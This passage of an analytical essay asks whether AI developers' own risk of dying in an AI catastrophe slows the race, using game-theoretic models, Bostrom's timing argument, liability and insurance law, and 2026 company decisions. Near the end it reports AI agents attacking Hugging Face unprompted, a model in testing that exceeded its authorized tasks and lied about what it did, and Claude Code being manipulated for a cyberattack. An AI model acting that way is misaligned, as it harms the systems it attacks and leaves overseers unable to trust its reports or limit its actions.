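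This is more favourable to the shared-fate argument than Tan's result. It suggests that fear of a shared catastrophe would slow companies down a lot if there were no prize for coming first. But Gan didn't measure how much companies want to win. The model assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, and Gan works out how strong the contest must be to make them do so. At that pace, another month of delay would remove 0.083 from the cumulative hazard (a running total of the risk). A company that was merely impatient, and counted only its own third of the danger, would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0075. Gan attributes the rest of the hurry to the contest, but companies that didn't believe in the danger would hurry just as much.

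### What success could add to a life

The next argument does not depend on having a rival. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for many years, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Everyone alive today will die, most within a few decades, and superintelligence might cure the diseases of old age. He considers only the interests of people who already exist.

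Suppose people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If success would extend life expectancy only to 60 years, perhaps because ageing turned out to be incurable, the same calculation gives a cut-off of 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%.

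Bostrom's 97% cut-off is the risk at which a launch stops raising life expectancy. He isn't recommending that anyone accept that risk, and he writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". The heading of his table, "Acceptable AI-risk", makes this easy to miss.

The 97% figure also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the 40 years shrink to about 18 and the 1,400 years to about 33, so the cut-off falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting can instead favor speed, since an impatient person who expects a much better life after superintelligence will want it sooner.

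Risk aversion also lowers the cut-off. As Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining years on heads and kills them on tails.

People could also launch later instead of never. A delay gives safety researchers time to reduce the danger, but some people die while they wait. In Bostrom's basic model of this choice, the best moment for a selfish person to launch is when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

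(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*)

where *m*₀ is the person's yearly risk of death before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the yearly risk afterwards, and *s* is the rate at which research reduces the danger. The table shows what this implies for three people if the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by a twentieth of its current level each year.

| Years the person expects to live without superintelligence | Risk at which to launch | Best delay |
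| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 61% | None |
| 40 | 32% | About 9 years |
| 55 | 25% | About 13 years |

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer earlier launch dates, and people who are satisfied and secure should prefer later ones. Most AI developers are rich, and many are healthy and far from old, so by his reasoning they have more to lose from a hasty launch than almost anybody. He adds that some people may want speed for reasons outside his calculation, such as glory, profit or influence.

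In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause before full deployment, often for months or a few years, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the real system to study. A developer who accepted his whole argument would therefore want to pause then, when a rival might be only weeks behind.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the paper on three grounds. It leaves out future generations, whom Bostrom weighted heavily in his earlier work. It assumes that people care mostly about their own well-being, whereas Häggström expects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. It also never mentions consent, although he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

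A purely selfish developer could ignore the objections about future generations and consent, because they are moral objections. The objection about people's actual preferences matters more here. If Häggström is right about the average person, most people fear death by AI much more than Bostrom's formulas imply, and most developers may too. But Häggström doesn't expect ordinary caution from AI's leaders. He thinks glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does, and he worries that Amodei will see Bostrom's paper as another reason to press ahead.

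### Developers who do not feel the danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, think that most of the people involved in building it have not calculated that the risk is worth taking. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they accept that some people at AI companies race because they think somebody else will build the technology anyway, but they consider this kind of explanation to be "somewhat overdoing things".

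People who hold this view point out that inventors have often harmed themselves by mistake. Max Valier, an Austrian who built rocket cars in the 1920s, died when one of his engines exploded. Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the gasoline additive he insisted was safe. Enthusiasm and wishful thinking are enough to explain these cases, without any race between competitors.

AI is different in that many of its leaders admit the danger. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction within a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Amodei gave a 10% to 25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong for civilization, and stressed that this left a 75% to 90% chance that everything would be fine. Bridge engineers, by comparison, aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, and a 10% risk is 10,000 times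 that limit. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have traded such estimates for so long that they no longer find them alarming.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many developers don't believe what they say about extinction the way people believe in looking for traffic before crossing a road. Around 2015, a founder could win attention and funding by warning that AI might end the world, but someone who called that prospect unacceptable got puzzled looks. They say that none of OpenAI's founders thought at the time that the problem might be truly difficult. If so, the industry selected for leaders who could talk about extinction without being afraid of it.

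Musk fits more than one of these explanations. He had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and said in 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on it until he realized that it would happen with or without him. Like Tan, he reasoned that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He added that, even if AI turned out badly, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Someone with that attitude is unlikely to hold back out of fear for his own life.

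Incentives and disbelief both lead developers to race, so it is hard to test which matters more. Their effects should differ when developers have a chance to slow down together. A developer who is afraid and races only because of rivals should welcome a limit that binds everyone, while one who isn't afraid has little reason to want it. In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing progress in AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported him. The commenter who argued with Sharpe had taken the lack of such calls as a sign that companies didn't feel trapped in a race.

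These calls are some evidence that the leaders feel trapped, but such calls are easy to make. At the end of the same month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Companies could also want common rules for commercial reasons. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading firms.

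### Why the models of the race disagree

Tan concludes that the size of the catastrophe can't stop a race, whereas *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that two sides can both prefer to pause once P(doom) is high enough. Tan assumes the rival will deploy if the player doesn't, while the Stag Hunt in the other paper allows the rival to pause as well. The table uses Tan's payoffs for the case where ruin is a loss of 1,000, and adds the possibility that nobody deploys.

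| If this player holds back, the rival | Payoff from holding back | Payoff from deploying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| deploys | −200 | −130 |
| also holds back | 0 | −130 |

A player who isn't sure what the rival will do should hold back if the chance that the rival deploys is below 65%, since 65% of −200 is −130. If ruin means a loss of 10,000, the cut-off rises to 96.5%. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters unless the rival is certain to deploy.

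In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan contrasts his account with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He thinks their model describes the period before a race begins, when players can still choose whether to cooperate, while his account describes a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration "is the default". So the disagreement is partly about whether the leading companies in 2026 could still stop.

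The number of rivals matters. If a developer has three rivals, and each has a 30% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 66%, just over the 65% cut-off. So a developer might have reason to race even if it thinks each rival will probably hold back.

The chance that a rival goes ahead isn't fixed, either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which disputes that racing is in a country's own interest, argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, restraint might also spread, though economists disagree about how far. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm can credibly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone can benefit. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only partially, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

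Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, while safety improves at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of what is safe, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The danger depends only on the more advanced AI, so a firm with a clear lead can lower the risk by pausing, whatever the other firm does, but the firm behind cannot.

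When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable, and the firms can instead advance only as fast as safety work allows. At intermediate levels, either pattern can be stable, much as in the Stag Hunt, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

A simple case shows why low risk leads to racing. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year when they race and by 5% a year when they keep pace with safety. If the risk jumps to a fixed level as soon as AI gets ahead of safety, both firms do better if both race, as long as that level is below 5% a year. The firms wouldn't want an agreement to slow down even if they trusted each other completely.

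In this model, the firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. The same should be true if the people in charge counted their own deaths. The risk to their own lives could then lead racing firms to hold back, but only when the firms can respond to each other.

To keep pacing themselves, firms have to know what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Tan expects openness to help only for a while. A player can be careful as long as monitoring shows that its rival is far from AGI. Once the rival is close, the player who is behind may rush out an unsafe system, because in Tan's model coming second means losing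 everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the firm that is behind earns less but stays in business, and it can catch up while the leader waits.

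## The view that most catastrophes miss the developer

Tan, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh all model disasters that hurt every company in the race. But many of the catastrophes people fear from AI would do little damage to AI companies and even less to their founders. A developer might fear extinction enough to slow down and still have no selfish reason to prevent mass unemployment or cyberattacks on hospitals.

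### Hinton's split

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, draws a similar line, though he is talking about countries. In an interview transcribed in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he said that people work together when they want the same outcome and compete when they want opposite ones. No government wants AI to take over, so he expects the United States and China to cooperate on preventing it. He also expects them to cooperate on making it harder to create new viruses with AI. On cyberattacks, fake videos and lethal autonomous weapons (which choose their own targets), he sees "no way they're going to cooperate".

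A new virus would cross borders, and an AI that had escaped Chinese control would be no safer for Americans than for the Chinese. By contrast, a cyberattack mostly hurts the country it is aimed at, while the attacker gains. Hinton gave another example of one-sided harm in *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), an interview on the podcast One Decision. He said that the main objection to invading a small country is that dead soldiers come home in bags, and he worries that autonomous weapons will remove that objection by taking the soldiers' place.

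He doesn't think the line is fixed. He hopes that after armies have used autonomous weapons, countries will be horrified enough to give them up together, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War. Even when countries share an interest, he doesn't expect the United States to collaborate while Donald Trump is president.

AI companies are in a different position from countries, so the split may not apply to them. It applies best to an AI takeover. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that Hinton told a 2023 conference that we are "all in the same boat with respect to the existential threat". He also said there that in a capitalist system nobody can stop Google from competing with Microsoft. In 2025 he told Zhao that neither companies nor countries would collaborate on making AI smarter, but he thought that countries could share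 techniques for making AI not want to take over without revealing how their smartest systems work. Companies could presumably do the same. If so, the shared danger gives them a much stronger reason to share safety methods, which they can do with little loss, than to slow down.

The comparison works less well for cyberattacks, because AI companies aren't usually trying to attack each other's customers. A government may want an attack to succeed, but the company whose model the attackers used would probably prefer that it failed. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it had disrupted a largely automated attack by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The roughly 30 targets included tech companies, banks, government agencies and chemical manufacturers, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI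 endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026). So AI companies can want to stop cyberattacks even if most of them wouldn't physically endanger their developers.

Mass unemployment would hurt governments more than AI companies. A government would have to deal with millions of jobless citizens, but Hinton expects the rich, who include the owners of AI companies, to get richer as other people lose their work. He also told Fortune that short-term profits drive the owners and that researchers mostly follow their curiosity. If he is right, many developers aren't weighing distant catastrophes.

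### Whose lives are at stake when a system fails

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents in complicated systems such as nuclear plants, aircraft and ships. In Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, the victims fall into four classes:

1. Operators, such as pilots and control-room staff.
2. People who use or supply the system, such as passengers.
3. Bystanders who have nothing to do with it.
4. Future generations, including unborn children.

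Perrow thought that systems become safer when powerful people are among the possible victims. Politicians and executives fly, so they have personal reasons to want safe aircraft and good crash investigations. They don't work on oil tankers, where the people most likely to drown are poorly paid sailors with little influence.

This comparison fits his claim but doesn't prove it. Airlines have other reasons to be careful, because crashes are hard to hide and frightened passengers can choose another airline. Trout (2025) makes a related distinction in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* between accidents that harm a company's customers and accidents that harm other people. A company has a reason to protect even customers who aren't powerful, because they can take their business elsewhere, but bystanders don't have that option. Trout therefore sees the most need for outside pressure where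 a rare, very large accident would hurt people who never bought the product.

An AI developer can be in any of these classes, or in none. If an AI system escapes from a company's servers, the staff are its operators. If a stranger uses the company's model to make a virus, the staff are bystanders like everybody else. If the model helps someone cut off the power in a distant country, the staff may not be victims.

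Possible victims also can't always prevent the harm. CAIDA's *normal accidents (perrow 1999)*, a lecture slide on the book, separates active risks from passive ones, where the victim can't control safety and somebody else usually makes the profit. Flying is a passive risk for passengers. A developer at one AI company faces a passive risk from every other company's models.

Even operators who control a system and could be harmed by it may not see an accident coming. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four alone, but not all four together. Perrow thought that some systems that could kill hundreds of people at once should be abandoned, sharply scaled back, or redesigned so that failures don't spread, and he didn't rely on operators' fear to prevent such accidents.

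Living with the danger of their work can make people careful without making them stop, as it did with the du Pont family. E. I. du Pont started making gunpowder beside the Brandywine river in Delaware in the early 1800s, and built the family house on the slope above the mills. The mills had thick stone walls on three sides and a light one facing the river, so that an explosion would blow out over the water. Explosions still killed workers there for about a century, and one killed du Pont's son Alexis in 1857, but the family didn't give up gunpowder.

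### Pollution near executives' homes

Some studies of pollution test whether companies do less harm near the people who run them. *CEO Hometown Preference in Corporate Environmental Policies* uses US government records of toxic releases from individual plants and finds about 30% less pollution at plants near the chief executive's hometown. The companies achieved this by spending on pollution controls, and local residents' health improved.

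An earlier version, *CEO Hometown Favoritism in Corporate Environmental Policies* (2022), put the difference at 20%. The study compares plants owned by the same company in the same year, so a generally cleaner company can't explain the result. Changes of chief executive provide a further check. Zhu, who presented the study at a finance conference, reported that after a change, pollution rises near the old chief executive's hometown and falls near the new one's.

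This is good evidence that the feelings of one powerful person can change how much harm a company does. It is weaker evidence for the shared-fate argument, because many chief executives have moved away from their hometowns. Zhu suggests that people feel attached to the place they grew up and want a good reputation there. A chief executive could have these motives of loyalty and pride without breathing the smoke. The effect was also stronger in badly governed companies, where managers can more easily spend shareholders' money on things that matter to them personally.

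Doshi, Dowell and Toffel come closer to measuring the effect of exposure. They studied thousands of plants after the US government required companies to disclose emissions of more chemicals. Plants nearer to their company's headquarters improved faster. The managers may have cared more about air they breathed themselves, but nearby plants are also easier to supervise.

Executives can also protect themselves by leaving. Levine, Lin and Wang (2023), in *Toxic Emissions and Executive Departures*, studied companies near newly opened toxic plants. The proportion of their executives who left each year rose from about 12% to 16%, and the companies' share prices fell by more than 10%. These executives didn't control the new plants, so moving was the obvious way to avoid the fumes. A developer does control the source of the danger, but a selfish one will still move if that costs less than delaying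 a release.

Unlike pollution from a chemical plant, most harms from AI aren't tied to a particular place. A chief executive can order better filters for one factory, but a company that releases a model worldwide can't easily release a safer one just for the founder's hometown.

### When the damage depends on who deploys

In Tan's race model, ruin costs each player the same amount whether its own AI or the rival's causes it. The extension below, which isn't Tan's, drops that assumption and takes only simple arithmetic. Let *D*₁ be what a player loses if its own AI causes the disaster, and *D*₂ what the same player loses if the rival's does. When the follower gets none of the prize, the advantage of leading is

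*πV* − *I* − (1 − *π*)(*D*₁ − *D*₂)

The table uses the earlier numbers: an 80% chance that the AI is safe, a prize of 100, an investment of 10 and a loss of 1,000.

| Who loses 1,000 in a disaster | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | Advantage of leading | Payoff from deploying with no rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both players | −130 | −200 | 70 | −130 |
| Only the follower | 70 | −200 | 270 | 70 |
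| Only the leader | −130 | 0 | −130 | −130 |
| Neither, only outsiders | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

The second row might describe a company whose AI finds security flaws in all the world's software, and the company fixes its own systems first. Being second is then much worse than being first, so the race speeds up. In the third row, the AI wrecks only the data centers of the company that ran it, so each company would rather let the other go first.

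The advantage of leading is 70 in both the first row and the last, so a company that is certain its rival will deploy has the same reason to get there first whether the disaster would kill its own staff or only strangers. The rows differ when the rival might wait. A company that would suffer with everyone else then compares −130 with 0 and holds back, while one that would harm only outsiders compares 70 with 0 and goes ahead. A catastrophe that misses the developer therefore removes even the limited restraint that shared danger can provide.

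A disaster cancels the advantage of 70 only if the leader loses 350 more than the follower, because the leader expects to bear that extra loss only 20% of the time. The direct harm from a disaster is rarely this uneven, but a court or a regulator could impose the difference.

### How much the company would have to pay

People who accept that most catastrophes miss the developer may reply that the law can shift the losses to the company. If courts make it pay for the damage, its owners have a financial reason to be careful even when they are in no physical danger.

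*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds a private liability, *P*, which only the leader pays and only if its AI turns out to be unsafe. The follower gets nothing, as before. Each player then deploys once the prize is bigger than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*P*) / *π*

Without a rival, a player who counts its own losses from ruin would wait until the prize was bigger than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

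The two thresholds are equal when *P* = *D*, so the private liability has to match the loss from ruin. With the numbers above, a liability of 1,000 raises the smallest prize worth racing for from 12.5 to 262.5, the same as without a rival. (The formula in Tan's December 2025 draft gives a required liability of zero in this case, but that doesn't follow from his equations.) If the follower kept a fifth of the prize, a liability of 737.5 would be enough.

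The revised paper sets a higher liability target of 2*D*, because ruin hurts two players and a company that paid only *D* would still ignore the harm to one of them. With a liability of 2,000, nobody deploys for a prize below 512.5. This target still leaves out the losses of everyone outside the race, which a regulator who cared about the public would have to add.

Tan recognizes that a fine due after human extinction is useless. He wants companies to hand over the money before they deploy, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. A company that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit it, even if nothing went wrong. Because the loss would be certain, the sum could also be much smaller. A certain loss of 70 is enough to cancel an advantage of 70, while a penalty that the company expects to pay one time in five would have to be 350.

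Tan accepts that no company or government could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks liability would work best for disasters that people survive. He also doubts that it could deter someone who expects winning to bring total dominance, since that person might regard the lost deposit as a fair price. He suggests combining liability with an agreement to share the winnings. With the same numbers, a sharing agreement on its own would have to give the follower 48.8% of the prize before both players waited as long as they should.

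### Companies that can't pay

Liability can also fail simply because the person who causes the damage can't pay for it. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter such "judgment-proof" people enough. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), which is about AI tools that give legal help, cites the economist Steven Shavell's explanation that people disregard any liability beyond what they own.

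Suppose an AI company is worth $900 billion and its system causes $5 trillion of damage. The victims can recover at most 18% of their losses from the company. Now suppose that a year of extra testing would cost $20 billion and cut the chance of the disaster from 2% to 1%. The testing would prevent $50 billion of damage on average, so it is worth doing. But it would save the company only $9 billion on average, because the company can lose no more than the $900 billion it is worth. A company that cared only about money would skip the testing.

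The people who run the company may lose even less. Shareholders can normally lose what they put into a company but not their houses or savings. A founder who had sold $1 billion of shares before the disaster would probably keep the money.

Trout asks whether AI companies could pay $20 billion, which he estimates is about the most that commercial insurance could cover for one company. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid that, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Startups were less able to pay. Much of their value was in software, brands and employees, and the employees could leave for a competitor because California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses. Some of those startups have since become rich enough to pay $20 billion without much difficulty, but a $5 trillion disaster would still bankrupt almost any company.

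Trout doesn't think judgment-proofness is the main reason the largest AI companies take too little care. He puts more weight on the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the fact that a company's safety research also benefits competitors who didn't pay for it.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts can't make a company pay damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or kills everyone. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that they act after smaller accidents instead. If a small accident shows that the company was also risking a much bigger one, the court would add punitive damages for the bigger risk.

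Suppose a company's AI agents break into outside servers and do $100 million of damage before the staff stop them. Suppose also that 999 out of 1,000 such failures end this way, and the other one causes the $5 trillion disaster, of which the company can't pay $4.1 trillion. Spread over the 999 smaller accidents, the unpaid amount comes to about $4.1 billion each. If the court adds that sum to the ordinary damages for each smaller accident, the company faces the full average cost of its carelessness while it can still pay.

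The calculation depends heavily on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. If it was 1 in 10,000, the extra damages should be $410 million, and lawyers could argue for years about which figure was right. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behavior, a requirement that Weil would drop. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and this one would be 41 times the ordinary damages. The proposal also works only if a smaller accident happens first, and a company whose model helps a terrorist on the first attempt may never have had a near miss to pay for.

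### The state of liability and insurance law

In the United States, a victim of an AI catastrophe would mostly have to rely on ordinary law. That usually means showing that the company's carelessness caused the harm, which is hard when few people understand how the system works. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* notes that many providers of AI legal tools limit their liability in their terms of service. Such a clause can affect a customer's claim but generally not a bystander's.

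Some lawmakers want to make AI companies easier to sue, and others want to protect them. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 and due to apply from December 2026, treats software as a product, so people injured by a defective program don't have to prove carelessness. In the United States, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in 2025. It would shield AI developers from some lawsuits over mistakes that professionals such as doctors and lawyers make with their tools, if the developers publish information about how the tools work. Because it covers errors in professional work, it would matter little after a pandemic. Trout favors strict liability for a narrow set of AI catastrophes, meaning that developers would pay even if they had been careful, but only up to a cap.

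Insurance could help because a company pays for it in advance. If an AI company had to buy $20 billion of cover and its yearly risk of a disaster that size was 1%, a fair premium would be $200 million a year. Halving the risk would save it $100 million every year, whether or not the disaster happened. The danger is moral hazard, where people take less care once somebody else will pay for their mistakes. Insurers can counter this by inspecting the company, charging more for bad practices or refusing to insure it.

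Little of this happens yet for catastrophes. Trout reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the small losses AI has caused so far, such as copyright claims. But he thinks those policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit how much the insurer will pay for any single mistake. Some insurers are adding exclusions for AI, while others, according to *Acting with AI* (2026), have begun selling policies specifically for it.

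Trout wants governments to require a few leading developers to buy insurance that covers only catastrophes. They would buy it from one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. Each developer would then have a stake in its rivals' safety. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and such companies would gain from a requirement to buy insurance, though he says his employer didn't fund the research.

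A mutual insurer would have to charge the more dangerous developer more, or let members check each other's work before anyone deploys. Suppose two developers in Tan's model split every loss equally. If the liability is 350, each pays 175 after a disaster, whichever of them caused it. Because the leader and the follower pay the same amount, the payment cancels out and the advantage of leading goes back to 70.

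No insurer can cover human extinction. Trout expects that preventing smaller catastrophes would also reduce the risk of extinction, because they probably share some causes. He has also suggested that governments charge AI companies a premium for the risks that private insurers won't take. This would act as a tax on dangerous development, and the government could spend the money on safety in advance.

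## Extinction and misaligned takeover: do developers who fear them hold back?

Liability would do little to deter developers from causing human extinction or a misaligned takeover, so if anything deters them, it is probably what they themselves would lose. These two disasters are also more likely to harm developers than the other five, so if developers' stake in their own survival doesn't hold them back here, it is unlikely to do so with the others.

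In 2026 several AI companies slowed down or promised to. Fear of death is one possible reason, but a company may also slow down because a government forces it to, because customers won't accept an unreliable product, or because it hopes its rivals will slow down too.

### What the heads of the companies say

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. Musk hadn't signed when it came out, although he had been warning about AI for years.

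| Leader | What he has said about the odds | Signed in 2023? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% that things go very badly (September 2025); rejects a fixed number (November 2026) | Yes |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Usually no number; a worst case of "lights out for all of us" (January 2023) | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No number, but more than zero and not negligible (July 2025) | Yes |
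| Elon Musk, xAI | 20% chance of annihilation (February 2025) | Not at its launch |

All four kept building, including those with a high P(doom). Musk, who gives one of the highest figures, announced xAI about two months after the statement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now objects to the idea of a fixed probability. He thinks building AI is not like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", because the danger depends on how people build it. He writes that the right choices can make the risks very small.

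That may be true, but if risk depends on care, the danger may not deter developers who think they are careful. Such a developer can believe that AI as a whole is very dangerous but that his own next model isn't, and only the risk from his own next model gives him a selfish reason to stop.

Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to find out in time if it can't.

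The leaders have also passed up a chance to support a ban that would apply to every developer. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, launched an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. It drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The heads of the four companies weren't among the people who launched it. A ban would have bound their rivals too, so fear of losing the race can't be their only reason for not backing it, unless they thought China would ignore it. In his essay, Amodei considers a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because he expects great benefits from AI.

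### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards that its models need as they become more capable. The company used to promise to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready, whatever its competitors did. Under the version that took effect on February 24, 2026, it no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

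Amodei was still worried. In January, he had written in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was "deeply unclear" whether its institutions were mature enough to use it.

Competition is the best explanation for the change, since pausing alone removes much of the danger only if the company has a clear lead. A frightened founder who was certain that rivals would carry on might have dropped the pledge, but so might an unafraid founder who wanted market share. We can't infer from the change which kind of founder runs Anthropic, only that fear wasn't strong enough to preserve a promise to stop alone.

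Around the same time, Anthropic did hold back a model, Mythos. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's skeptical post on Tech Trenches, cites Amodei's later account that the company withheld it from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This fits the new policy, since Anthropic was ahead at the time.

The law probably wasn't why Anthropic held Mythos back, at least at first. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the Trump administration had been restricting new models for two months, and Anthropic had already held Mythos back for about three months when those restrictions began. Fear of extinction doesn't explain the decision very well either. The main worry about Mythos was its skill at finding security flaws, which threatened people with vulnerable software far more than it threatened the lives of Anthropic's staff.

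### Staff who signed and a researcher who quit

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It doesn't ask any company to slow down yet.

Amodei signed, as did Anthropic's co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories in a copy of the list from that day.

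People who are afraid of dying but think their own company can't save them would sign a letter like this. Its signers acknowledge that no laboratory can realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But people who aren't afraid could sign it too, because they gave up very little by signing. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the letter seems unlikely to have been a staff revolt.

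The companies had a legal motive as well. Anthropic had just suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Fortune describes the government as acting with few rules and little transparency. A company in that position might prefer an international system with published rules even if its leaders did not expect AI to kill them.

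Jacob Coxon gave up more for his opinion than the signers did. He worked at OpenAI, then as a researcher at Anthropic, and resigned in September. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives by rushing toward AI that improves itself, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese edition of an explainer by the Ukrainian outlet UA.News.

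Coxon's resignation is poor evidence that fear for their own lives makes developers hold back, and conscience explains it much better. Quitting barely lowers a researcher's own risk if the company hires a replacement, so one who cared only about his own life should have stayed and collected the shares. Coxon may have hoped that resigning publicly would lead to new laws, which could make him safer, but one person has little chance of achieving that.

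### Amodei's call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He wrote this because AI had been speeding up the development of the next AI since about the summer, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face without being instructed to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

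He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety work.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and the steps that would slow it down depended on others. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". One would expect a leader to say this if rivals were the main obstacle, but also if he were willing to be careful only when it did not hurt his company commercially.

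The essay's one passage about Amodei's own survival gives a reason to build AI. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. For someone with this history, death by illness may be easier to imagine than death by AI. Bostrom's argument about life extension also favors building AI.

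### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests, the model had given false accounts of what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks people had authorized. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

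The faults are mild versions of the ones that could lead to a takeover. An AI system that ignores the limits of its task and lies about doing so would be hard to control if it were much more capable. So some people at OpenAI may have seen the test results as a sign of takeover risk as well as of an unreliable product.

The decision protected customers, though. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between a model that gives up too easily on hard tasks and one that persists by doing things nobody approved. A business that gave the second kind of model access to its files would have good reason to complain.

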